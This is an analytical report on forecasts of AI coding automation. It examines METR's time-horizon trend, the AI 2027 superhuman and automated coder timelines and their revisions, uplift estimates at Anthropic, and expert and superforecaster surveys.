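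Their curve also predicted better than a version of METR's method, beating it on all 12 of their measures of accuracy when they repeatedly fitted the curve to some families of tasks and tested it on the others. For some models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, their changes moved estimates outside METR's confidence intervals. METR had judged in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) that changes of this kind were relatively unlikely to do so.

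Nguyen and Fithian did not dispute that measured horizons have grown exponentially. They plotted each model's estimated ability directly, without converting it into human time, and after rescaling, the graph was almost identical to METR's. METR may therefore have tracked ability well even where its figures in minutes were misleading.

Forecasts depend heavily on this conversion because "a month" is an amount of human time. The tasks they analysed stop at about 30 hours, and nobody knows whether the same conversion holds beyond that. If a 150-hour task is barely harder for AI than a 40-hour one, horizons could quickly pass a month without ability improving any faster. If it is much harder, horizons could stall even while models keep improving at the same rate.

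Gregory Lewis (2026) made a broader version of this argument in *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*. He accepted that benchmarks can usually rank models correctly, but not that they show how many times better one model is than another. He argued that questions such as whether progress is accelerating have no sound answer without a scale on which equal steps mean equal gains. Human time has familiar units, but a doubling need not be the same amount of progress each time.

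The human times are uncertain too. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a LessWrong post, tested how much this uncertainty affects the results. METR's method treats each task's length as exact and ignores people's failed attempts. Counting those attempts raised horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

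That stability is to be expected. If the people METR timed had all taken twice as long as they should have, every horizon would be twice as long, but the number of months between doublings would be the same. An error of a factor of 2.3 would shift a forecast date by only 1.2 doublings, or a little over four months at the current pace.

ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people. METR would then have underestimated how long those tasks take an average professional. Because recent models' horizons depend most on the long tasks, the true growth would be faster than METR measured.

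### Computing power and the pace of growth

Anyone extrapolating the trend needs to know why horizons have grown so quickly, and none of this explains it. *METR Time Horizons*, a post written after the January revision, estimated that horizons had recently grown about tenfold a year (doubling every 3.6 months), compared with about threefold a year (doubling every 7.6 months) before 2024. The post predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizable share of labs' spending on computing power.

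The reasoning is that a lab can increase a small part of its computing power much faster than the whole. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lab uses 3% of its computing power for reinforcement learning and increases that amount tenfold a year while its total grows threefold. The share rises to 10% after one year and 33% after two, and would have to exceed 100% after three. Once the share reaches 100%, computing power for reinforcement learning can grow no faster than the total. If each tenfold increase had multiplied horizons by ten, horizon growth would fall from tenfold a year to threefold, and the doubling time would return to about seven and a half months.

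A slowdown in the total would also matter. Labs cannot triple their spending every year indefinitely, because chips, electricity and investors' money are limited.

METR's figure of 3.6 months suggests that the slowdown had not clearly arrived by November 2026, although the change of tasks makes it hard to be sure. AI may also be counteracting the slowdown by speeding up research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) mentions another METR study from that month, heavily redacted, which found that AI might be roughly doubling the pace of progress at Anthropic. If so, better methods could make up for some of the lost growth in computing power. The argument is a good reason not to assume that the current pace will last, but the date it gives for a slowdown depends on budgets that labs mostly keep private.

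### What horizon would amount to the job?

Transformer's *Against the METR graph* complains that people often share METR's graph as evidence that AI will soon replace much of the knowledge workforce. No point on the graph marks where that would happen. METR explicitly rejects the idea that AI could automate jobs once it reaches an eight-hour horizon, the length of an engineer's working day.

One reason is that the people METR timed were new to the code. In a small test on METR's own software, contractors new to the code took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems as the people who maintained it, and models' success matched what the contractors' times would predict. If the same ratios applied to the newest results, a 27-hour horizon would equal 1.5 to 5.4 hours of a maintainer's work. At the current pace, that would put AI 8 to 15 months further behind than the graph suggests. The gap might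 be smaller for an agent with good access to a company's documents and past decisions.

Cotra suggested that a fairly modest horizon could be enough. Several people cannot usefully share a one-hour debugging task, because each step depends on the last. But a company can split a month of work into pieces, and projects that take years of labour almost always consist of smaller ones. She therefore suggested that if agents could consistently complete tasks of, say, 80 hours, some could act as managers and divide projects of any size among others, so a longer horizon might add little.

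She doubted that this would fully work, because people who understand the whole project make better decisions about their part of it. Splitting a six-month project cleanly enough for workers without that understanding might take two months. The word "consistently" also matters, because LeCun's point about accumulating errors applies to the pieces of a project too. If agents have an 80% chance of completing each of ten pieces, they will complete all ten at the first attempt only 11% of the time. Tests may also not expose a bad decision about how the pieces fit together.

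The most important gap is that METR's horizons come from well-specified work that a computer can score. Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that horizons on real work inside OpenAI and Google are far shorter. In November METR also tried some tasks that depend on judgment. According to Newsroom America, it asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Engineers need this kind of judgment to decide whether a feature is worth building, and a horizon of 27 or 167 hours on checkable tasks does not measure it.

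## The superhuman coder milestone and its changing dates

*AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, describes a leading lab that fully automates coding and then builds superintelligence during 2027. It was accompanied by the best-known attempt to choose a time horizon at which AI could take over a lab's programming and to forecast when AI would reach it. The authors have since moved their dates for automated coding later and then earlier again. They have also changed the milestone, so an old date and a new one may refer to different things.

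### What counts as a superhuman coder

The coding forecast behind the scenario comes from Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*. They call an AI a superhuman coder if a leading lab could use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many agents as it has research engineers. The agents must also complete the coding tasks of AI research, on average, 30 times as fast as the lab's best engineer. Those tasks cover every researcher's speciality but include only carrying out experiments, not devising or choosing them.

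A lab with 200 research engineers would therefore need to run 6,000 agents, each able to do in eight minutes a job that takes the best engineer four hours. The definition sets a very high standard for task automation at a single company, but it doesn't require other employers to have the system or anyone to lose a job.

### Two ways to date it

The first method extends METR's time-horizon trend. Lifland and Jurkovic started from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon of 15 minutes at 80% success, then estimated the horizon a superhuman coder would need on METR's tasks. Jurkovic's median estimate was 1.5 months. Lifland's was 10 years, with an 80% range from one month to 1,200 years.

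Lifland and Jurkovic put the current doubling time at 4.5 months but were unsure it would stay there. Going from one-month to two-month projects seems to be a smaller step for people than going from one day to two, so later doublings might come faster. Lifland gave a 45% chance to steady doublings, 45% to doublings that each take 10% less time than the last, and 10% to doublings that get slower. Jurkovic's figures were 50%, 40% and 10%. If the doublings speed up, *n* of them take 4.5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ)/0.1 months. The table applies the steady and accelerating patterns to the two targets, starting in March 2025 and counting 2,000 working hours as a year.

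| | Jurkovic's target, 1.5 months | Lifland's target, 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Doublings needed from 15 minutes | 10.0 | 16.3 |
| Date if every doubling takes 4.5 months | December 2028 | April 2031 |
| Date if each takes 10% less time than the last | August 2027 | April 2028 |

The full model also added about four months for making the AI cheap and fast enough, and subtracted about one month because labs have better models than the public. It then shortened the wait further because AI would speed up AI research along the way. With these adjustments, both forecasters got a median of 2027.

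The second method, benchmarks plus gaps, starts from RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks such as making training code run faster. Lifland and Jurkovic forecast when models would match the best people on five of these tasks. A curve fitted to past scores gave a date in 2026. They then listed what such a model would still lack and estimated how many months it would take to close each gap at the 2024 pace of progress. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, supplied its own estimates.

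| Gap (median months to close) | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month-long tasks | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Very large codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Vague requests without tests | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several connected projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills specific to a leading lab | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| 30 times the agents at 30 times the speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything they had overlooked | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
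| Sum | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

Adding the medians gives only a rough total, but it shows where the forecasters disagreed. FutureSearch was the most optimistic about long tasks and by far the most pessimistic about working from a vague request without tests. METR's horizons measure the first much better than the second. The method gave medians of 2028 for Lifland, 2027 for Jurkovic and 2032 for FutureSearch.

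Each forecaster then gave an overall median that allowed for factors outside the models, such as geopolitics. Jurkovic's was 2028, Lifland's was 2030 and FutureSearch's was 2033, all later than the scenario's date. Lifland's and FutureSearch's 80% ranges ran past 2050. Kokotajlo and colleagues eventually added a note to the scenario explaining that 2027 had been the year they thought most likely and that their medians were somewhat later. A median can be later than the most likely year because a milestone can arrive decades after that year but only a few years before it.

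### The argument over faster-than-exponential growth

In June 2025 the pseudonymous writer titotal published a long critique of the model, aimed chiefly at the assumption that doublings speed up. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less, infinitely many doublings take only 45 months. The horizon then becomes infinite in December 2028, so the model reaches any target a forecaster chooses by that date. titotal argued that there was too little evidence for such a powerful assumption, which made the forecast oddly insensitive to how good current models were.

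The arithmetic supports the second complaint. If the best model in March 2025 had managed 15-second tasks instead of 15-minute ones, then under steady doublings Lifland's ten-year target would arrive about 27 months later than in the table, but under accelerating doublings it would arrive less than four months later. Lifland and Jurkovic had pointed to METR's faster recent trend as evidence of acceleration, but acknowledged that the trend came from few data points.

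Lifland accepted some of the criticism but defended accelerating growth in principle. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, makes the same defence in *AI Futures Model* (2025). It argues that some future AI will outperform people on tasks of any length, so its horizon will be infinite, and that steady doublings never reach infinity. This is a good reason to expect growth to accelerate eventually, but much weaker support for the claim that it had already begun to accelerate in 2025, or for the figure of 10%.

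In May 2025, after earlier feedback, Lifland had already moved his models' medians from 2027 to 2029 for the first method and from 2028 to 2030 for the second. In December the authors added a disclaimer that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment". They also disclosed a bug that had exaggerated how much AI would speed up research before it could do all the coding. In their example, the code gave a speed-up of 3.06x halfway to the milestone instead of the correct 1.87x. Fixing the bug moved the median by about nine months.

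Mistakes in Lifland's models affected his overall forecast less than they affected the models' results. He had deliberately set the forecast later than those results, to allow for mistakes he hadn't found yet.

### Six forecasts of three milestones

| Published | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | – | 2030 | First forecast |
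| May 2025 | Superhuman coder | – | 2029 and 2030 (his two models) | Feedback on the models |
| December 2025 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early or mid-2032 | Smaller speed-ups before full automation |
| 2 April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | Faster growth in horizons, better coding agents |
| 16 August 2026 | Automated coder | Slightly earlier | Slightly earlier | New methods using uplift and revenue |
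| 10 November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 | Likely in 2027 | METR's assessment of Anthropic |

An automated coder is an AI so useful that a lab would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The definition drops the superhuman coder's requirement for 30 times the agents at 30 times the speed, so this milestone should arrive somewhat earlier. The definition also compares AI alone with people alone, so a lab could reach the milestone and still keep every engineer, because the two together might do better than either.

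The change of milestone makes the December 2025 shift to later dates look smaller than it was. With median settings, the old model predicted a superhuman coder in 2027 or 2028, and the new model predicted one in 2032. The AI Futures Project attributed most of this difference to better modelling of how automation speeds up research, and less of it to developments in AI since April.

New evidence played a larger part in the spring. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) cites METR's revised tasks, strong results from new models, and the rapid growth of Claude Code, whose annualised revenue had passed $2.5 billion nine months after its release. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. Impressed by Claude Opus 4.6, he also cut the horizon that an automated coder would need, at 80% success, from three years to one. That second change, which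 rests on his judgment of what the job requires rather than on the trend, by itself removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months at his new pace.

Since August the group has forecast what will happen if AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Its April 2025 forecast also assumed no deliberate slowdown. In between, the group's documents implied that its forecasts allowed for a slowdown, while some authors assumed there would be none. If governments or labs hold AI back, a late arrival of the superhuman coder won't show that the recent forecasts were wrong.

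### Forecasting from uplift

In August 2026 Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, introduced a method that avoids having to decide what time horizon amounts to an automated coder. It extrapolates the uplift that AI gives a lab's engineers. An uplift of 1x means no help at all, so the part that grows is (uplift − 1). If that part doubles every *d* months, the wait is:

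months = *d* × log₂((target uplift − 1) / (current uplift − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2x, a doubling time of 5 months and a target of 20x. The uplift above 1x has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months. That puts the automated coder in May 2028. The full model is more complicated but gives similar results.

Anthropic's staff gave much higher estimates than 2x. In surveys, their reported coding uplift rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months. The gain above 1x therefore grew from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months. The forecast uses a longer doubling time of 3.5 months, because Claude Mythos Preview was further ahead than the long-run trend would predict. The table shows how much the date depends on the inputs.

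| Current uplift | Doubling time | Target | Wait from August 2026 | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 5 months | 20x | 21 months | May 2028 |
| 4x | 3.5 months | 20x | 9 months | May 2027 |
| 2x | 5 months | 32x | 25 months | September 2028 |
| 1.04x | 5 months | 20x | 44 months | April 2030 |

The full model implies the 32x target in the median case. The 1.04x figure comes from METR's follow-up trial with open-source developers, and Kokotajlo treats it as roughly a lower bound because the trial had selection problems. Varying only the starting point among plausible values spreads the date over three years.

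There are good reasons to distrust the staff estimates. In a May review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) judged that the company's survey of how staff used its models was only weak evidence, because of its small sample, its framing and because people have difficulty judging their own speed-up. Kokotajlo answers that a constant bias would leave the doubling time unchanged. If staff always report three times the true gain, the reported gain doubles as often as the true gain. But their exaggeration may have grown as the models became more impressive, and even a constant bias makes the starting point too high.

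Kwa, a METR researcher, has tried to infer how much AI speeds up work from the amount of code Anthropic produces, which avoids relying on people's own estimates of their speedup. The eightfold rise in merged code is hard to interpret. By Amdahl's law, if coding was half of the work, even infinitely fast coding could only have doubled the output. Either AI sped up the other half too, or much of the new code needed less thought and checking than the old.

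Kokotajlo was struck that he reached nearly the same date using uplift, revenue and time horizons. This agreement is weaker evidence than three independent measurements would be, because he chose the inputs to each by judgment. The authors acknowledged that they might have unconsciously leaned towards inputs that confirmed their existing views. They had mostly avoided looking at the results before choosing inputs, though Lifland had seen the simple uplift model's results before he chose his.

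### METR's look inside Anthropic

Within three months, a new kind of evidence had made these forecasts out of date. From August to October 2026, a small METR team spent eleven weeks studying whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, interviewing about fifteen staff and examining internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

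Much of the public evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3.

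METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further over the next year. But AI still couldn't make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model.

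Outsiders can't check the central judgment, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers go faster. METR took no payment apart from free use of Claude, and was willing to disagree with Anthropic publicly. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. However, METR depends on labs' goodwill for future access, and one member of the team had declined a job offer from Anthropic.

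Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI was speeding up overall progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7. METR's numbers imply roughly the same speed-up, since 80% of a 90% gain is a 72% gain. *AI 2027* had forecast a speed-up of that size for about five months later. In August, even Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive in the group, had implied less than a 4% chance of reaching it by November.

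The authors then turned to a further milestone, the superhuman AI researcher, when a lab would rather rely on AI researchers alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. Such a system has to choose good experiments as well as program them. In August, Kokotajlo gave it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. In November, all the authors thought it would probably arrive in 2027, and their simple extrapolations ranged from July 2027 to mid-2028. In their model, automated coding normally comes first, so the update also implies an earlier automated coder.

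Their most aggressive method deserves less trust than the extrapolations. They kept the August model, discarded every simulated future without a 1.7x speed-up in November 2026, and got a median of February 2027 from the rest. But the remaining futures were a small, unusual subset of the model's simulations, and the model had just proved badly wrong for reasons they could not settle on.

### From faster progress to faster researchers

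A lab that makes progress twice as fast must have sped up its researchers by much more than 2x. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) reached a figure of about 10x in three steps. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and had not seen the redacted evidence.

Cotra first notes that models improve through both better methods and more computing power. If AI speeds up only the methods, they must improve more than twice as fast to double the overall rate of progress. If methods used to supply half of all progress, they must improve three times as fast, since 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 = 2. If they supplied two thirds, 2.5 times as fast would be enough. Cotra allows for a range of 2x to 3x.

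Second, finding better methods takes experiments as well as people. She assumes that the rate of discovery is proportional to the square root of labour times the square root of computing power for experiments. If computing power stays the same, discovering methods three times as fast takes nine times the labour, so a range of 2x to 3x in speed becomes 4x to 9x in labour.

Finally, researchers use up the easy ideas sooner when they work faster, and then need even more labour to keep up the new pace. This brings her estimate to about 10x, which she calls very uncertain. She compares it to each researcher living through ten days for every calendar day. Anthropic staff have informally reported a similar uplift, about 12x, from internal models.

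The estimate depends mostly on the second step. If labour had an exponent of 0.7 instead of 0.5, a threefold gain in methods would take about 5 times the labour, and with an exponent of 0.3 it would take about 39 times. The staff reports are a useful check, but they have the same weaknesses as the earlier surveys. If the 10x figure were right and applied to coding, Kokotajlo's August method would require only about one more doubling to reach 20x, and would put the automated coder in about April 2027.

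### Doubts about the November update

Anthropic's acceleration, which began in late 2025, may be a delayed one-off benefit from models that reason at length before answering. The blogger nostalgebraist pointed out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's models showed a similar doubling in pace in 2024, when OpenAI introduced such models and agents were still too weak to have caused it. METR agrees that causes other than AI probably contributed in late 2025, but thinks AI explains most of the speed now. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that could settle the question.

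Tadepalli (2026) at first largely endorsed METR's findings but became less comfortable with them within weeks. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, he argues that METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power used to train models, but that growth in the computing power used for experiments probably explains part of the acceleration. He adds that evidence about AI research is of little use for predicting how quickly AI will master other fields. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) accepts that a shortage of computing power could still slow progress later, but he thinks the speed-up so far rules out the strongest claims that extra labour is useless without more computing power.

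Other readers found the report less surprising. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, noted that six weeks earlier Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5x, while Greenblatt had expected only 1.15x to 1.3x for the year. He thinks people who changed their forecasts sharply should have changed them sooner. In Mowshowitz (2026), *Quickly, There's No Time*, he still puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

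### How the authors graded AI 2027

None of the dates for a superhuman or automated coder can be scored yet, but the AI 2027 scenario also contains many smaller predictions about the period before that milestone. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the predictions for 2025 with what had happened, in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*. They found that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the predicted pace and that most of their qualitative predictions were on schedule. They raised the figure to about 75% in July, and in August gave a range of 70% to 90%.

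The authors also use the grade to forecast. At 75% of the scenario's pace, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60% it would arrive in early 2028. This method only stretches the scenario's timeline, but the scenario's central claim is that progress will speed up sharply once AI does the coding. Getting 2025 and 2026 roughly right is only weak evidence for that later speed-up.

The grade also depends on the authors' own choices. In February, averaging by category gave 58% to 66%, while averaging the individual predictions gave 75% or 84%, depending on whether they used the mean or the median. In August they dropped some older predictions, including those about benchmarks in mid-2025, and left out China's computing power for lack of data. Some of the measures are benchmarks, which Naam argues are a poor guide to real work.

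A single figure for pace can be awkward, as the estimates of uplift show. The authors now think AI was helping labs less in early 2025 than they believed when writing the scenario, so their August grade for uplift was especially low. Three months later, the same group put the overall speed-up from AI five months ahead of the scenario. Uplift and the pace of progress are different quantities, but they are closely linked, and the assessment changed mainly because METR had seen data that nobody outside Anthropic could previously use.

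## Forecasting surveys and tournaments on AI coding

The AI Futures Project graded its own predictions. In a forecasting survey or tournament, many people answer the same question, and the organisers set the deadline and the measure in advance. This makes the forecasts easier to score than an executive's remark. But most of the questions are about test scores or what AI could do in principle, and hardly any questions about engineers' output or jobs have reached their deadlines.

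### The AI Digest survey for 2025

Between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025, AI Digest, a website about AI progress, asked people to forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025, and 421 responded. Almost three quarters of them had professional or academic experience in AI, but most of those had five years or less. Epoch AI, a research group, analysed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project. It reported that half of the respondents thought machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

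Two of the tests were especially close to programming. SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems taken from real Python projects on GitHub, and a model's score is the share it fixes. RE-Bench, which Lifland and Jurkovic also used, is a set of research engineering tasks on which a score of 0 means no improvement on the starting code and 1 means matching human experts.

| Question | Figure given to respondents | Median forecast | Result, end of 2025 |
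|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Cybench (security competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

The respondents were slightly too optimistic about SWE-bench Verified, almost exactly right about RE-Bench, and too pessimistic about Cybench and revenue.

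Their forecast for SWE-bench Verified is less impressive than it looks, because partway through the survey OpenAI announced o3 and reported a score of 71.7%. AI Digest's *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025) excludes that score because o3 had five attempts at each problem, and an engineer at work can't run the hidden tests to find out which attempt is right. Still, somebody who had predicted 71.7% for the end of the year would have missed by 9 points, and the median forecaster missed by 7. The match on RE-Bench is also partly luck, since the 1.13 comes from one model, Gemini 3 Pro, on five of the seven tasks, and Epoch AI thinks other models might have scored higher.

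Some respondents also gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. For SWE-bench Verified, 87% of the ranges contained it, but for revenue only 58% did. This suggests that respondents were much too sure about revenue, but one result per question can't establish whether people's ranges are generally too narrow, because all the ranges for a question are tested against the same outcome.

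Part of the error in the revenue forecasts came from the survey, which gave a figure for OpenAI that was several months old. Epoch AI puts the correct starting point for the three companies at about $6.4 billion. Many respondents had expected revenue to double or triple in a year, but it grew almost fivefold from that starting point, while tripling would have brought it to only $19.2 billion.

People who expected human-level AI by 2030 did about as well on the benchmarks as people who expected it later. AI Futures Project staff did well overall. Of 413 forecasters, Jonas Vollmer came 10th, Thomas Larsen 16th and Kokotajlo 41st. But according to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, Vollmer's worst question relative to other forecasters was SWE-bench Verified, and the other two did worst on RE-Bench. All three had expected faster progress than occurred. Lifland decided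 how each question resolved and chose the scoring method, so he stayed anonymous on the leaderboard.

Smaller groups also forecast the same SWE-bench result. In February 2025, ten forecasters gave a median of 94.2% in Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on SWE-bench Verified* (2025), a question from a Harvard student group on AI safety. That was 13 points too high, and the result fell below even the forecasters' lower quartile of 90.5%. By October, traders betting play money in Manifold's *What will be the best performance on SWE-bench Verified* gave a 59% chance to the correct range, 75% to 85%, but they had already seen most of the year's models.

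### Where the 2026 survey stands

AI Digest's second survey closed on 25 January 2026 and covers benchmarks, revenue, public opinion and uplift. For software engineering, it replaced SWE-bench Verified with the doubling time of METR's time horizon. The organisers will calculate this doubling time much as METR does, but will use only models that set a record in the twelve months up to the latest record.

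In March, traders in the Manifold market *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?*, which copies the survey question, gave a 53% chance to a doubling time below four months. They spread their bets almost evenly over the possibilities up to four and a half months. One trader calculated that the answer would be 3.7 months if METR published nothing more.

METR's November estimate of a 3.6-month doubling time would fall in the range from 3.5 to 4 months, which traders had given 17%. But the rules allow a new set of tasks only if it is a clear successor of comparable difficulty, and METR's new tasks are harder. The choice of tasks could change which range wins. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours on the old tasks in late 2025, and the best public models reached 27 hours on the new ones a year later. Combining those figures gives 2.4 doublings in twelve months, or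 about five months per doubling. Lifland will make the final decision.

A commenter on Manifold also informally polled METR's staff about the longest horizon that METR would report by the end of 2026. Twelve people gave an average probability of 68% that it would pass 16 hours, and ten gave an average of 29% that it would pass 32 hours. The longest so far is 27 hours, with under four weeks left. Cotra, who came third in the 2025 survey, made a similar forecast in January but later replaced it with a much higher one.

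### What AI researchers expected in 2022 and 2023

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has run the largest surveys of published AI researchers. In October 2023 it wrote to researchers who had published in six leading journals and conferences and received 2,778 responses, a response rate of 15% (*2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2023). It asked when each of 39 tasks would become feasible, meaning that one of the best-funded labs could get AI to do the task within a year if the lab chose to. A task can count as feasible before anyone has built a product that does it.

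Each person considered four tasks and, for each task, gave three pairs, each a year and a probability. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) fitted a curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves, and found the year when the average reached 50%. The table shows those years for the six tasks closest to software and AI engineering. AI Impacts added all but the Python task in 2023. The last column is a judgment, because most questions did not specify a test or a judge.

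| Task, without further human input | 2022 survey | 2023 survey | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write simple Python code, such as a sorting program, from a specification and examples | 2027 | 2025 | Met by 2024 |
| Download and fine-tune an open-source language model | – | By 2028 | Met |
| Build a website that takes payments securely | – | By 2028 | Almost certainly met |
| Locate and repair a security hole in popular open-source software (more than 100,000 users) | – | By 2033 | Almost certainly met |
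| Replicate a machine-learning study | – | 2035 | Probably met |
| Carry out a machine-learning study and write a paper good enough for a leading conference | – | 2042 | Unclear |

The forecast date for simple Python code moved two years earlier in a single year but was still too late. The 2022 respondents expected to wait five years for something that existing tools could nearly do, since GitHub's Copilot had been suggesting whole functions since 2021. The question's wording may partly explain the late forecasts. It required a system to work from only a definition of a sorted list and some examples of lists being sorted, so a strict reader might have excluded a model trained on thousands of sorting programs.

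The evidence for the harder tasks comes from projects of similar or greater size. Agents have built a C compiler, which is a much bigger job than a payments website, although someone would still have to check that the website was secure. By November 2026, models matched or beat most of the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimisation, so replicating a study is probably within reach about nine years earlier than forecast. Carrying out a new study also requires a good research question, and METR's staff considered none of the models' designs for new AI tests useful, so the last row is more doubtful.

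Progress between the two surveys changed respondents' forecasts for some tasks much more than for others. Across the 32 tasks in both surveys, the forecast date moved earlier for 21 and later for 11, and the average moved one year earlier. The forecast date for machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people moved thirteen years earlier, from 2060 to 2047.

### "All tasks" and "all occupations"

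AI Impacts asked other respondents when machines would be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people. They answered 2116, 69 years later than the date for every task. An occupation consists of tasks, so the two dates ought to be close. AI Impacts told both groups to consider whether automation was feasible, not whether anyone would adopt it. In a review for the RAND research institute, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) describe the later date as requiring economic deployment, but the question explicitly excluded that.

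Grace and colleagues could not explain the gap. Only the question about tasks asked people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before answering the question about occupations, people had to estimate when four particular jobs, including surgeon and truck driver, would be automated, and to name a job that would be among the last. Thinking about real jobs may have reminded them of difficulties that the phrase "every task" does not bring to mind.

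Respondents most often named "Computer and Mathematical" jobs as among the last to be automated, with 91 answers, ahead of scientific research and healthcare. That group includes software developers, but it also includes many of the respondents' own jobs, and people tend to know more about what makes their own work hard. Smaller changes in wording also affected the forecasts. People gave a date 17 years away when asked for the year in which machines would have a 50% chance of doing every task, but their answers implied 34 years when they were asked for the probability in particular years.

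With differences this large, readers can infer little from a headline such as "AI researchers expect full automation by 2047" about when the same researchers expect programmers to lose their jobs. The answers are also old. In July 2025 Grace told AlexChalk (2025, *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*) that results from a 2024 survey should be out soon, but in early 2026 Sarma and colleagues still treated the 2023 survey as the latest large one.

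### Experts and superforecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute compares specialists with superforecasters, people who have an unusually good record of predicting world events. Its 2022 tournament had 169 participants. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the 38 questions with known outcomes. Four of them were about AI performance on mathematics, general knowledge and reading, which both groups badly underestimated. On average, AI experts had given the actual results a 25% chance and superforecasters about 10%. Under the logarithmic scoring rule, the superforecasters did about 1.5 bits worse per question than the AI experts.

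The Forecasting Research Institute's newer panel, which it surveys repeatedly, has forecast AI coding directly. In late 2025, the institute asked the panel what the best AI score would be on the hardest problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a test based on programming contests. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, five years ahead of the forecast.

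The miss is less dramatic than it sounds, as a reader pointed out, because the set had only 15 problems. The experts' forecast of 14% for 2026 amounts to about two problems, and GPT-5.2 solved five. Earlier models had already solved three between them, though no single model had solved all three.

In spring 2026 the panel forecast the length of task that AI would complete 80% of the time on METR's tests by the end of the year. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports medians of 3.4 hours from experts and 3.5 hours from superforecasters, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Before the survey closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview.

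The experts' longer-range forecast was that AI would reach eight hours in 2030, while superforecasters said 2028. The experts' forecasts imply that the time horizon would double about every seven months as it rose from 1.5 hours to 3.4 by December, but would then take well over two years to double. Medians from separate questions need not fit together exactly, but few people would defend such an abrupt slowdown if they saw it written out. METR's November figure of 27 hours is for 50% success. Horizons at 80% success are usually four to six times shorter, so the equivalent at 80% is probably between 4.5 and 7 hours. At the current pace, AI would reach eight hours by about February 2027.

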